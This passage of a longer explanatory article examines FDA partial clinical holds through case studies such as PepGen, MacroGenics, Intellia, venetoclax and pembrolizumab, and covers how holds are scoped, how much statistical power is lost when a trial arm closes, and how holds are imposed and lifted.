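The partial hold was still in force, and PepGen was running new mouse studies and discussing more of them with the FDA. Meanwhile, the company had filled a third cohort abroad at 12.5 mg/kg, and everyone in that cohort had received up to three doses (PepGen, 2026). The hold had done little to slow the trial, but PepGen's end-of-Phase 2 meeting with the FDA, expected in the second half of 2027, depended on the hold being lifted.

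Whatever the FDA meant to limit, its hold in practice applied only to patients in the US. It protected them from a possible danger but also kept them out of a trial that may have been helping people elsewhere. The agency could have let US patients enroll at 5 mg/kg, or with slow infusions, but the public record doesn't show whether it considered this.

### Heart damage at 50 micrograms

The MT-0169 case looks better suited to a dose cap. Molecular Templates was testing the drug in people with relapsed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Clinical Trials Arena reports that two participants who received 50 micrograms per kilogram (mcg/kg) developed heart problems. One had myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and the other had cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). Neither had symptoms, and both recovered fully within two months.

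The company cut the dose by 90%, to 5 mcg/kg, and resumed treatment under an amended protocol. It then completed cohorts at 5 and 10 mcg/kg and saw no heart problems or other serious adverse events. One patient on 5 mcg/kg was in his seventh month of treatment and had a stringent complete response, meaning sensitive tests found no sign of the cancer.

The FDA's partial hold stopped new enrollment at every dose, but patients already in the trial continued treatment. The agency could have prohibited only doses above 10 mcg/kg and let the company recruit patients at the lower ones. It asked for a report on the two heart cases, an explanation of the choice of 5 mcg/kg, and data on the balance of benefit and risk at the reduced doses.

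The evidence that the lower doses were safe was thin, which could justify a hold that at first seems broader than the danger. Only four people had received 5 mcg/kg. If that dose damaged the heart in a quarter of patients, there would still be about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that all four would escape harm, so four people are too few to tell a safe dose from a fairly dangerous one. The 10 mcg/kg cohort adds some reassurance, as does the large gap between both doses and 50 mcg/kg, but a reviewer could reasonably want to see the full records before more people joined.

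The FDA's request for data on benefit points to another difficulty, which is that a dose can also be too low. Myeloma patients who take a safe but ineffective dose bear the burdens of a trial and may miss a treatment that would have worked. A cap helps only if some dose below it is worth taking, and one excellent response is encouraging but weak evidence that such a dose exists.

The patients already in the trial had taken the drug for some time, doctors knew how their hearts had reacted, and at least one of them was doing very well. So the FDA could let them continue even if it was not confident enough to let new patients start.

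### A lower dose before the first patient

The FDA asked for a lower dose of DNL952 before anyone had taken the drug. Denali Therapeutics had developed it to replace an enzyme that patients with Pompe disease lack. The enzyme breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. Without it, glycogen builds up and weakens the muscles.

Denali disclosed in December 2025 that the FDA had put its proposed Phase 1 trial on hold during the 30-day review of its IND. Some mice had reacted to the drug with hypersensitivity, an excessive immune response. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA slaps hold on Denali's plans for phase 1 rare disease trial*, the agency wanted the protocol changed to include a lower starting dose, different criteria for admitting patients, commitments on safety monitoring, and stopping rules, which specify the results that would end or interrupt treatment.

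The FDA held Denali's whole proposed trial, although the remedy was largely a change of dose and precautions. A partial hold would have preserved little, because Denali had no lower-dose cohort already running that could continue while the FDA blocked the higher doses. PepGen, by contrast, had patients in other countries, and Molecular Templates had patients under treatment. Denali's problem was the proposed starting dose, and the company had to write a new one into the protocol before the first patient could receive anything.

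The scope of a hold is a poor guide to how long it will last. Denali's hold was broad but probably easy to answer. BioSpace's *FDA Pauses Denali’s Pompe Plans Due to Preclinical Safety Signals* notes that the FDA did not ask for more animal studies. Denali expected minimal delay, had already replied, and planned to begin the trial in the first half of 2026. PepGen's hold was only partial, but it required new evidence, and the company was still waiting in November.

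### What a dose cap takes for granted

A dose cap protects people only if the harm rises with the dose. Toxic effects on the liver or heart often do, so a person who takes a third as much is usually safer. Allergic reactions depend less on the dose, and someone with a strong allergy may react badly to a much smaller amount than other people tolerate. This is a good reason for the FDA to have asked Denali for better monitoring and different admission criteria as well as a lower dose. In PepGen's extension study, which offers its drug to patients from earlier trials, one participant stopped treatment because of a hypersensitivity reaction, although the company reported no serious adverse events.

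Even when more drug does more harm, a partial hold has to limit the right quantity. A limit on each dose won't prevent damage that builds up over a year, and a limit on the total amount won't prevent a dangerous peak if a nurse gives the infusion too quickly. The FDA can combine limits, such as those on the size of a dose, the speed of infusion and the number of months, but it first has to know or suspect which of them matters.

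The cap also depends on how well the sponsor can control what people take. Control is close to complete when a nurse gives an infusion in a clinic, but weaker when patients take pills at home, because a patient could take three 30 mg pills and reach the 90 mg dose that the FDA has held. For outpatient trials in depression, pain and dementia, where patients are more likely to take too much, the ICH standards recommend considering whether to study overdose in animals sooner. A sponsor can hand out a few days' supply at a time and count the pills that come back, but it can't be sure whether a patient took a missing pill or threw it away.

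## Holds that stop enrollment, a patient group, a study arm or one protocol

When a lower dose wouldn't solve the problem, the FDA can instead restrict who takes the drug, what they take with it, or who runs the trial. For example, a drug may be dangerous at the only dose that works, or only in people with a particular disease, or only alongside another medicine.

### New patients wait while current patients continue

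Lorigerlimab is an antibody from the US company MacroGenics. It blocks PD-1 and CTLA-4, two proteins that restrain the immune system, so immune cells attack tumors more freely but may also attack healthy organs. The Phase 2 trial LINNET tested it in ovarian cancer that resists platinum chemotherapy and in clear cell gynecologic cancer, an aggressive type that can start in several organs. All patients received 6 mg/kg every three weeks, with no comparison group.

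Doctors grade side effects from 1 to 5, where grade 4 is life-threatening and grade 5 is death. On 23 February 2026, MacroGenics (2026) announced that four of the 41 patients treated so far had suffered grade 4 reactions. Two had a severe shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The fourth had too few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, went into septic shock and died. The company had already paused enrollment and told the FDA, which then imposed a partial hold. No new patients could join, but those already in the trial could stay on the drug.

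The FDA probably let current patients continue because they had more to lose than new ones. Before the first infusion, nobody knows whether lorigerlimab will shrink a particular patient's tumor. A few months later, doctors can see on a scan whether it has, and if so, stopping treatment could let the tumor grow back. Stopping some drugs suddenly can also be dangerous in itself. For example, people who abruptly stop an epilepsy drug may have more seizures.

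Later results from LINNET support this reasoning. According to MacroGenics (2026), tumors shrank substantially in four of the 16 clear cell patients whose response could be assessed, and all four responses were continuing on 1 September. These patients had all started treatment before the hold, so an order to take everyone off the drug would have ended treatment for any still receiving it. With only 16 patients, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

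Current patients also remained at risk. Side effects related to the drug eventually led 24% of the 41 patients to stop taking it. Not all current patients were benefiting, since the cancer was under control in only seven of the 16 clear cell patients. An order that lets everyone continue relies on doctors to notice when a patient is taking the risk without benefiting.

The hold lasted 44 days. When it ended on 8 April, MacroGenics (2026) said new patients would join under a revised protocol with extra precautions against blood and heart damage. A month later, MacroGenics (2026) dropped the ovarian cancer cohort because too few patients had responded. It also halved the dose for the next 20 clear cell patients to 3 mg/kg, hoping to improve safety and keep the benefit. According to Oncology Pipeline's *MacroGenics changes its tune on Linnet*, the lower dose appeared to be a response to the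 earlier fears about toxicity.

By 1 September, the trial had treated only one more person than in February. The FDA had allowed enrollment to resume almost five months earlier, so the hold accounts for only part of the delay. The company had also changed its plans for the dose and for one of the two diseases.

#### A hold over tubes and bags

The FDA can stop enrollment even if nobody has been hurt. In July 2020, Pieris Pharmaceuticals (2020) announced a partial hold on two Phase 1 trials of its cancer drug PRS-343, given alone and in combination with another drug, atezolizumab. The FDA wanted another laboratory study of how PRS-343 behaved with various infusion materials, and cited no adverse events when it telephoned the company.

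Such a study checks, for example, whether the drug sticks to the tubing or the bag, and how long it can stand after a nurse dilutes it. If part of the drug stays in the tubing, the patient receives less than the protocol specifies. Researchers might then conclude that a dose is safe when nobody has received it.

Current patients continued to receive PRS-343, although any fault in the tubing would have affected them as much as new patients. The FDA therefore can't have separated the two groups by this hazard. Unlike with new patients, doctors had already seen how current patients reacted to the drug the way the clinics were giving it, and some current patients were probably benefiting.

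Pieris' *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on PRS-343 Phase 1 Studies* (2021) reports that the FDA lifted the hold in January 2021. A request for a laboratory test had kept new patients out for six months, about four times as long as the hold on LINNET, where a patient had died. Pieris had hoped to start a Phase 2 trial in 2020 but was still planning it when the hold ended.

### One disease at a time

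A drug can be equally toxic to two groups of patients and still be a reasonable risk for only one, because the groups may differ in the severity of their illness, their age, their other medicines and their chances of surviving a bad reaction. The FDA can therefore let trials of the drug in one disease go ahead before trials in another.

Nexiguran ziclumeran, or nex-z, is a gene-editing treatment from the US company Intellia Therapeutics for transthyretin amyloidosis. In this disease, a protein made in the liver folds into the wrong shape and builds up in other organs. The buildup causes heart failure in some patients and nerve damage in others. Nex-z uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene for the protein in liver cells. Intellia was running a Phase 3 trial for each form of the disease, both using a single 55 mg infusion.

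On 29 October 2025, the FDA put both trials on hold. A patient in the heart trial had a grade 4 rise in transaminases, enzymes that leak into the blood from injured liver cells. The patient also had too much bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears. Intellia's protocol required a pause after such a result.

Each trial had its own IND, so in the FDA's terms these were two full holds, and the FDA could lift one without the other. It lifted the hold on the nerve trial first, which Intellia (2026) announced on 27 January. It lifted the hold on the heart trial on 2 March, according to Intellia (2026). For those five weeks, people with nerve disease could enroll while people with heart disease could not, as might happen under a partial hold limited to one disease.

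| | Nerve trial (MAGNITUDE-2) | Heart trial (MAGNITUDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | About 60 | About 1,200 |
| Share assigned to nex-z | Half | Two thirds |
| Time on hold | 90 days | 124 days |
| Changes in both trials | More liver tests; advice on short steroid treatment if enzymes rise soon after the infusion; exclusion of people with certain liver abnormalities | The same |
| Further exclusions | None announced | People with recent cardiovascular instability, or whose heart pumps out less than 25% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat |

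BioSpace's *FDA Lifts One of Two Clinical Holds on Intellia's ATTR Gene Editing* quotes analysts at the investment bank William Blair, who thought the FDA was probably being more careful with the heart trial because it had older patients and many more of them. If the true rate of severe liver reactions were one in about 450 treated people, we would expect about 0.07 among the 30 people on nex-z in the nerve trial and about 1.8 among the 800 in the heart trial. But each participant would face the same risk in either trial. Age and a failing heart are better reasons to treat the two groups differently, because they can make the same liver injury harder to survive.

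Accounts conflict on how the patient with liver injury died. Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* reports that the liver toxicity later led to death. Beaney (2026), in *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia’s ATTR-CM gene therapy trials*, cites Intellia's chief executive as saying that the patient, a man in his 80s, died of an infection and that an investigation had found no connection with the liver injury. Intellia had an interest in that conclusion, though it was also in the best position to know the medical details. Either way, a life-threatening liver reaction was serious enough to justify the hold.

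The hold couldn't take anyone off nex-z, because patients receive it once and the change to their liver cells is meant to be permanent. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) gives the company's estimate that 450 people had already received it. For them, the useful precautions were blood tests and prompt care, while only people who had not yet had an infusion could avoid the risk altogether.

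Both trials have since resumed. On 5 November 2026, Intellia (2026) reported that the nerve trial had enrolled more than its target of 60 patients and that the heart trial was still recruiting. The company had also begun giving doctors the results of tests for HLA genes. These genes affect how the immune system recognizes cells, and they vary widely between people. If one version turns out to identify the people at risk of liver injury, a future restriction could apply to them instead of to everyone with heart disease.

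#### When the drug slows the cancer and more patients die

The venetoclax case weakens the argument for letting current patients continue. Doctors were already using venetoclax for some leukemias when AbbVie, one of its developers, tested it in multiple myeloma. The BELLINI trial added venetoclax or a placebo to two established myeloma drugs in 291 patients whose cancer had persisted or returned after treatment.

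The FDA warned in March 2019 that 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax (21%) had died, compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%). Yet the typical patient on venetoclax went about 22 months before the cancer worsened, compared with about 12 on placebo. A doctor who looked only at a patient's tumor measurements could have thought the drug was helping while it was raising that patient's risk of death.

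The FDA stopped new enrollment in all trials of venetoclax for myeloma. Patients who were benefiting could continue, but only after learning of the deaths and consenting again. This was stricter than the terms MacroGenics announced for LINNET, which simply allowed current patients to stay on the drug. The hold did not affect the approved use of venetoclax in leukemia, where separate trials had found that the benefits outweighed the risks.

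The hold had covered myeloma as a whole, but in June 2019 the FDA let one trial, CANOVA, resume enrolling patients with one genetic type of the disease. Their cancer cells had a particular exchange of material between chromosomes 11 and 14, known as t(11;14). In BELLINI, the drug had seemed to work especially well in this group, without the same increase in deaths. AbbVie agreed to new safety measures and to revised rules for ending the trial if the drug looked unlikely to work.

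The genetic distinction had a sensible biological basis, because myeloma cells with t(11;14) often depend on the protein that venetoclax blocks. But it also came from examining small subgroups of a trial after the results were in, which can make chance differences look important. CANOVA missed its main goal in 2023. Patients on venetoclax went about ten months before their cancer worsened, compared with about six on the alternative treatment, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. The FDA may still have been right to reopen the trial, because it can be reasonable to continue research in a group before the drug has been proved to work there.

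### One combination of drugs

Pembrolizumab, sold by the US company Merck as Keytruda, is another antibody that blocks PD-1. By 2017, the FDA had approved it for several cancers, and Merck was testing it in many more. Merck tested it in myeloma alongside dexamethasone, a steroid, and either pomalidomide or lenalidomide, two related drugs that alter the immune response.

Two Phase 3 trials compared these combinations with and without pembrolizumab. KEYNOTE-183 had 249 patients whose myeloma had persisted or returned after treatment, and KEYNOTE-185 had 301 who had not yet received any. In each trial, about half the patients received pembrolizumab. An independent committee that monitored the results noticed more deaths among them, and in July 2017 the FDA halted both trials. It published these figures the following month:

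| Trial | Drugs that both arms received | Deaths with pembrolizumab | Deaths without it | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-183 | Pomalidomide and dexamethasone | 29 | 21 | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.85) |
| KEYNOTE-185 | Lenalidomide and dexamethasone | 19 | 9 | 2.06 (0.93 to 4.55) |

The hazard ratio compares the rates of death in the two arms, so 2.06 means that patients on pembrolizumab died at about twice the rate of the others. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the results. Both intervals include 1, the value for no difference, so neither trial alone ruled out chance. Simply pooling the two trials gives a hazard ratio of about 1.75, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.8. This calculation ignores differences between the patients, but it helps explain why the FDA took the pattern seriously before either trial was conclusive.

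The FDA also put a partial hold on KEYNOTE-023, an earlier trial with several cohorts. The hold applied only to the cohort that combined pembrolizumab with lenalidomide and dexamethasone. Patients in that cohort and in the two larger trials stopped taking pembrolizumab.

Merck described the orders on KEYNOTE-183 and KEYNOTE-185 as full holds because they stopped each trial completely. The orders were partial holds under the drug center's definition if other trials under the same IND went ahead. Merck's trials of pembrolizumab in other cancers continued, as did the drug's approved uses.

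The FDA could in principle have closed only the pembrolizumab arms, but there would have been little point in continuing the comparison arms alone. Each trial had just two arms, so nothing would have remained to compare, and patients in the other arm were taking drugs they could also get outside a trial. KEYNOTE-023 was easier to divide because no cohort served as another's control.

Defining the hold by the drug combination also made sense beyond Merck's program. In September 2017 the FDA placed holds on myeloma trials in which Bristol-Myers Squibb and Celgene were combining similar antibodies with the same class of drugs. The deaths in Merck's trials were evidence about those combinations too, even though other companies made the antibodies. A hold limited to Merck's antibody would have left patients in the other trials exposed to what might be the same danger.

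Merck did not restart either Phase 3 trial. The deaths had various causes, and it remained uncertain why the combination might have been harmful. The FDA could act without settling on a single cause because it knew which drugs the patients had been taking together. That is much easier to establish than how the drugs interact in the body.

### One investigator or one hospital

An investigator's misconduct can endanger participants even when the drug and the protocol are acceptable. Under its guidance on such misconduct, the FDA may hold a whole study or a single study site, provided the misconduct exposes participants to an unreasonable and significant risk. Examples include inventing safety results, failing to report serious adverse events, and enrolling people whom the protocol excludes for their own protection.

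Suppose the doctor at one of six hospitals in the invented Trial 2 has been recording normal liver results without doing the tests. The FDA can hold the trial at that hospital while the other five continue. Some of the doctor's patients may be able to transfer to another hospital, and the sponsor can propose a different doctor to take over the site.

This kind of hold protects patients sooner than disqualification, the formal process by which the FDA bars an investigator from testing unapproved drugs. Disqualification lets the investigator contest the findings and can take a long time. Patients shouldn't have to rely on an untrustworthy doctor in the meantime, although a doctor may also lose a study over an accusation that later proves wrong.

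A hold on one site is too narrow if the sponsor missed the invented results because it never compares hospital records with what investigators send in. False data can also cause harm outside the held site. If the sponsor used the invented liver results to decide that 30 milligrams was safe, it has to redo that analysis without them.

Losing one site usually reduces a trial's statistical power moderately. Trials often assign patients to treatments separately at each hospital, so a lost site removes roughly equal numbers from every arm. Trial 2 would have about 83 patients on the drug and 83 on placebo instead of 100 and 100. Closing one arm does more damage because it unbalances the comparison and removes a dose.

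### What it costs to close an arm

Suppose the sponsor of the invented pill starts a Trial 4, with 100 patients on placebo, 100 on 30 milligrams and 100 on 90 milligrams. Researchers measure the change in each patient's symptoms on a scale, and the standard deviation, which describes how much patients typically vary around the average, is 10 points. The standard error measures how far the observed difference between two arms is likely to stray from the true one by chance:

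standard error = standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two arms. With 100 in each, the standard error is 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 1.41 points. If the FDA closes the 90-milligram arm after 40 patients and the placebo arm still reaches 100, the standard error rises to 10 × √(1/40 + 1/100) = 1.87 points.

That comparison now has 140 patients but is only about as informative as one with 57 in each arm. If 90 milligrams improves symptoms by 4 points more than placebo, the original design had an 81% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and the shortened comparison has a 57% chance.

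| Patients on 90 mg | Patients on placebo | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true 4-point benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.41 | 81% |
| 40 | 100 | 1.87 | 57% |
| 40 | 40 | 2.24 | 43% |

The last row may give the fairest comparison. If the 90-milligram arm closes halfway through recruitment, placebo patients who join later may be healthier or sicker than earlier patients, or have better general care. A cautious analyst would therefore compare the 40 high-dose patients mainly with the placebo patients who joined during the same period, and there may be only about 40 such placebo patients.

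Adding patients to the other arms helps the 90-milligram comparison only a little. If the sponsor gave the 60 unused places to the two remaining arms, 30 to each, the standard error for 30 milligrams against placebo would fall usefully, from 1.41 to 1.24. For 90 milligrams, it would fall only from 1.87 to 1.81, and even an unlimited number of placebo patients could not bring it below 1.58. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 patients on the high dose, and the hold prevents the sponsor from adding more.

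These figures also assume that all 40 finished their treatment. If they had to stop when the arm closed, many would have no result for the full course. Researchers would know what a month of 90 milligrams did, for example, but not what the planned six months would have done.

#### Learning which dose is best

A trial with several doses should show how the response changes as the dose rises. Suppose patients on 30 milligrams improve 3 points more than those on placebo. The benefit at 90 milligrams could still be 3 points, if 30 milligrams already has the drug's full effect, or it could be 6 or 9. Without the high-dose arm, the sponsor can't tell which is true and may choose a dose that is safe but weaker than necessary.

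The loss is large even if the benefit rises in a straight line with dose. With three full arms, the standard error of the estimated benefit from each extra 30 milligrams is 0.46 points. It rises to 0.62 if only 40 people take 90 milligrams, and to 1.41, about three times the original value, if the FDA closes that arm before anyone joins. High doses provide much of the information about the slope because they are furthest from placebo, but they are also the most likely to be stopped over safety concerns.

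A reviewer who suspects that 90 milligrams damages the liver should still close that arm rather than expose another 60 patients to the dose for better data. The lost data matters when the evidence of danger is weak or when a less drastic precaution, such as weekly blood tests, would protect patients about as well.

#### Keeping people from guessing their treatment

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who receives which treatment. This keeps hope and disappointment from influencing the results, which is especially important for outcomes like pain or tiredness. Closing an arm can reveal who was in it. If the sponsor closes the 90-milligram arm and tells its 40 patients to stop their pills, they and their doctors learn which dose they were taking.

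Patients in Trial 4 who don't get the call also learn that their chance of taking the real drug has dropped from two in three to one in two. Some may leave to try another treatment, and those who feel no better may leave soonest. If those who leave are mostly on placebo, the patients who remain will make the placebo arm look healthier than it really was, and the drug will seem less effective.

The sponsor can protect the blinding by moving the 40 patients to 30 milligrams in pills that look the same. A pharmacist with access to the treatment list makes the switch, and everyone in the trial learns that the high dose has stopped but not who was on it. This works only if 30 milligrams is safe for people who have already taken more, and their later results no longer show the effect of either dose alone. The blinding also can't be kept for a patient who needs special care because of the dose already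 taken, since the doctor has to know what that dose was.

An enrollment-only hold avoids most of these problems. If the FDA stops new patients from joining Trial 4 when each arm has 40, nobody finds out which treatment each patient is getting, and the arms stay the same size. The standard error for each comparison is 2.24 while recruitment is suspended, but it can still fall to 1.41 if the FDA lifts the hold and the sponsor fills the remaining places. However, the 40 people on 90 milligrams keep taking the dose that caused the concern.

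## How a partial hold is imposed, answered, widened and lifted

The FDA can impose a partial hold with a phone call, but the sponsor usually needs weeks or months of work to get it lifted. The procedure is the same as for a full hold. In the invented program, suppose blood tests in Trial 1 show signs of liver injury in several of the eight people on 90 milligrams.

### From a blood test to an order

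Reviewers may find a problem when they read a new IND or protocol, but once a trial is under way they often learn of problems from the sponsor. If there is reason to think the drug caused a serious, unexpected reaction, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 15 days of concluding that the reaction must be reported. The limit is seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

The FDA must then try to settle the matter with the sponsor before issuing an order, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The manual for the FDA's drug center requires a team leader or more senior manager to take part in that discussion. The sponsor of the pill might avoid an order by offering weekly blood tests or voluntarily dropping the 90-milligram dose.

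The sponsor and the FDA have less time to talk during the 30-day review of a new IND. The biologics center aims to ask for any missing information by day 21, as resources allow. That leaves nine days for the sponsor to answer and for reviewers to read the response.

The director of the division that reviews the IND makes the final decision. In the drug center, the director may not delegate it further. Reviewers recommend a hold or argue against one, and a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer files a separate explanation. The director may consult a more senior official but doesn't need permission from a court or an outside committee. This is partly why the FDA can act within days.

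The director's division can give the order by telephone, with only a brief explanation, but the full written reasons must follow within 30 days. Until then, the sponsor has to obey the order without knowing exactly how to get it lifted. The biologics center may arrange another call to clarify the reasons, but under the center's staff manual the sponsor can't use that call to argue against them.

The drug center's letter gives the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. Reviewers may add other complaints but must label them as nonhold issues. If they ask for an explanation of the liver injuries and suggest a better symptom questionnaire as a nonhold issue, the sponsor can get the hold lifted without changing the questionnaire.

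The sponsor of the pill might go through these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The sponsor reports the liver injuries, and talks with the FDA begin |
| 9 March | The FDA holds the 90 mg dose by telephone |
| 8 April | Last day for the FDA to send its written reasons |
| 1 May | The sponsor sends its reply |
| 15 May | Last day for the drug center to tell the sponsor that the reply is incomplete |
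| 31 May | Last day for the FDA to decide, if the reply is complete |

The hold lasts 83 days if the FDA uses all the time it has. The FDA takes 60 of those days, and the sponsor takes the other 23 to reply after it receives the letter. The rules set no deadline for that reply. A sponsor that only has to rewrite a protocol may answer within days, but one that needs a nine-month study in dogs will take most of a year.

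### What counts as an answer

The FDA has 30 days to answer a sponsor, starting only when it receives a complete response. In the drug center, this means a reply that addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, even if it doesn't resolve them. Suppose the sponsor addresses the FDA's concern about the liver by arguing that the people with liver injury had all been taking large amounts of a common painkiller. If the reply also addresses every other deficiency, the FDA must answer within 30 days, but it may reject the argument and continue the hold.

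The FDA's manual for its biologics center defines a complete response as one adequate for deciding whether to lift or continue the hold. This seems to give reviewers a little more room to reject a thin reply as incomplete, although elsewhere the manual describes a complete response as one that addresses all the hold issues.

The drug center gives itself 14 days to warn a sponsor that its reply is incomplete, and the biologics center gives itself 30. If the sponsor then needs two weeks to supply what is missing, and the FDA takes its full 30 days to review the new version, the exchange can take 58 days in the drug center and 74 in the biologics center. A sponsor can also send a partial response and promise more data later, but the FDA's 30-day limit doesn't apply to a partial response.

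After reviewing a complete response to a full hold, the FDA can do one of three things:

- It can continue the hold, because the reply doesn't resolve every deficiency or because reviewers have found new ones in it.
- It can lift the full hold and impose a partial one, so that trials go ahead with specific restrictions.
- It can lift the hold and let every trial proceed.

The second outcome means that a partial hold is sometimes a stage in reopening a program. For example, a sponsor whose whole IND is on hold over liver injury might show that 10 milligrams is safe while the evidence on 30 is still unclear. The FDA could then allow studies at 10 milligrams and keep the hold on 30. A partial hold can also be lifted in stages.

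Under the rules in the eCFR, a hold stays in force even if the FDA misses its 30-day deadline. The drug center's manual describes such delays as rare. When one occurs, the center's staff must notify the sponsor and discuss how far the review has got and what they are doing to finish it.

This is the reverse of the rule for a new IND, under which the sponsor may begin if the FDA does nothing for 30 days. The difference is reasonable, because the FDA has already found a specific problem in a trial on hold. But it also means that a division short of reviewers may let a doubtful new trial start, and may keep a trial on hold after the sponsor has fixed the problem.

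### Appeal, inactive status and termination

A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. It normally raises a scientific dispute with the reviewing division first and can then appeal to more senior officials. The trial stays on hold during the appeal, so many sponsors will find it more useful to send the data the FDA wants, even if they think the request is unnecessary.

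The appeal provision refers to disagreement with the "reasons cited" and doesn't mention scope, but a sponsor could still challenge the scope by disputing the reasons. If the FDA held the 30-milligram dose because of injuries at 90 milligrams, for example, the sponsor could argue that those injuries don't show an unreasonable risk at 30.

Inactive status and termination both apply to a whole IND:

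| | Inactive status | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| When the FDA can use it | Nobody has entered a trial for two years, or every trial has been on hold for one year | Grounds include unreasonable danger to participants, false statements, and failure to follow the rules |
| The sponsor's chance to object | 30 days, if the FDA starts the process | 30 days to respond, then a possible hearing |
| What happens without an objection | The FDA may make the IND inactive | The IND ends |
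| How trials can start again | The sponsor submits a new plan and protocols, and waits up to 30 days | After an emergency termination, the FDA can reinstate the IND if new submissions remove the danger |

A partial hold can't trigger the one-year rule, but it could contribute to an IND becoming inactive under the two-year rule. If the FDA stops new enrollment in the only open trial, existing patients may stay on the drug for years while nobody new enters. The FDA may terminate an IND that has been inactive for five years or more.

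The FDA has to give a sponsor more formal protection before it terminates an IND than before it holds a trial. It must normally propose the termination in writing. If it rejects the sponsor's reply, it must offer a hearing, which the sponsor has 10 days to request. In an emergency, the director of the whole center, rather than of one division, can terminate the IND at once, and the hearing comes afterward. These steps make sense because termination ends every trial under the IND. A hold needs fewer formal steps because the FDA can reverse it, although a small company may run out of money before that happens.

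One ground for termination is failure to obey a hold, but it refers only to holds imposed under the paragraph on trials without an adequate and well-controlled design. A sponsor that ignored a hold on the 90-milligram dose in Trial 1 would probably fall under a broader ground, failure to comply with any other applicable requirement.

### Who stopped the trial?

Companies don't always use "partial clinical hold" in the FDA's sense. A company may announce a partial hold when it has paused a trial itself, or it may pause a trial and receive an FDA order soon afterward. Outsiders often have only the company's account, because the FDA generally doesn't disclose that an IND exists unless someone has already made it public.

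A recent and rather confusing example is KITE-753, a CAR-T therapy, for which technicians alter a patient's own immune cells to attack a chosen target and doctors then return them to the patient. Kite, owned by the US company Gilead, was testing it in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gibney (2026), in *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*, reports that Gilead disclosed the hold on two studies on 29 October 2026. He describes the stop as a voluntary pause at first, but also writes that the company placed the partial hold.

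A company can't impose a clinical hold on itself, since the regulation defines a hold as an order from the FDA. Kite most likely paused the trials and the FDA then issued an order, but Gibney's wording doesn't establish this. The FDA's biologics center, which reviews CAR-T therapies, has a procedure for this. When a sponsor reports that it has stopped a study for safety reasons and is investigating, the FDA may impose a hold without first trying to resolve the problem. The hold changes little for patients that day, but the sponsor can no longer restart the study on its own.

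In December 2025, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo paused enrollment in a Phase 3 trial of ifinatamab deruxtecan for small cell lung cancer after more patients than expected died of interstitial lung disease, which inflames and scars the lungs. This pause was also called a partial clinical hold, but the name doesn't show whether the companies needed the FDA's permission to resume.

Reports of the same hold can also differ. In 2023 the FDA stopped iMMagine-1, the US company Arcellx's trial of a CAR-T therapy for multiple myeloma. Onco This Week's *Clinical Hold Announced for iMMagine-1 Ph 2 Clinical Program* calls it a clinical hold, but BioWorld later called it a "temporary partial clinical hold". Arcellx said it was responding by working with the FDA and expanding the options for bridging therapy, the treatment that controls a patient's cancer until the CAR-T cells are ready.

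A voluntary pause can also stop part of a program. In August 2026, Novartis suspended studies of its CAR-T therapy rapcabtagene autoleucel (rap-cel) in autoimmune and neurological diseases. BioSpace's *Novartis pauses CAR T studies due to 3 deaths* reports that three patients had developed a severe inflammatory reaction that led to fatal complications. Novartis let its cancer studies continue.

Novartis drew this boundary by disease, but the risk may exist on both sides of it. Analysts at William Blair noted that CAR-T therapies had caused the same reaction in people with blood cancer. They thought the rapid manufacturing process might make the cells multiply too much, although some patients might also be unusually prone to inflammation. If manufacturing is to blame, people in the cancer studies are at risk as well. Novartis could still defend its choice, because someone with advanced cancer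 may have more reason to accept the risk than someone with lupus.

Bristol Myers Squibb paused trials of a similar therapy at about the same time, after inflammatory reactions that it described as temporary and reversible. *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns* (Wu, 2026) reports that this pause was also voluntary. According to BioSpace, it was unclear whether the company had stopped all of its studies of the therapy. A hold order would have had to identify the studies it covered, though the public might not have seen the order.

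### When the first boundary is wrong

The FDA sometimes discovers that a partial hold should have stopped more. It can widen the hold without a special procedure by issuing another order by telephone, provided it has grounds for stopping the additional trials or patients.

This happened within days to pacritinib, which the US company CTI BioPharma was testing in myelofibrosis, a cancer that scars the bone marrow. In early February 2016, the FDA imposed a partial hold because more patients had died on pacritinib than on the comparison treatment in the PERSIST-1 trial. No more patients could start the drug, including those due to switch to it from the comparison treatment. Patients already taking it had to stop if they had not benefited after 30 weeks.

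The FDA then saw similar early survival results from a second trial, PERSIST-2. The causes of death included bleeding in the brain, heart failure and cardiac arrest. The FDA imposed a full hold, and everyone on pacritinib had to stop taking it immediately. The partial hold was meant to protect patients who were benefiting, but a patient whose spleen was shrinking could still have a fatal bleed.

Because of the wider hold, the main analysis of effectiveness in PERSIST-2 could include only 221 of the trial's 311 patients. The others had joined too recently. That analysis found no significant difference in survival between the treatments. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2017, after CTI had agreed to test lower doses, and in 2022 it approved pacritinib for myelofibrosis patients with very low platelet counts. The danger may therefore have been smaller than the early data suggested, but the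 FDA could not have known that in February 2016, when two trials had shown the same warning sign.

In May 2022, the FDA imposed a partial hold on a Phase 1 trial of FHD-286, a leukemia drug from the US company Foghorn Therapeutics, after a patient died with suspected differentiation syndrome. In this condition, leukemia cells mature rapidly under treatment and set off dangerous inflammation. In August, after more deaths had been linked to the syndrome, the FDA widened the order to a full hold.

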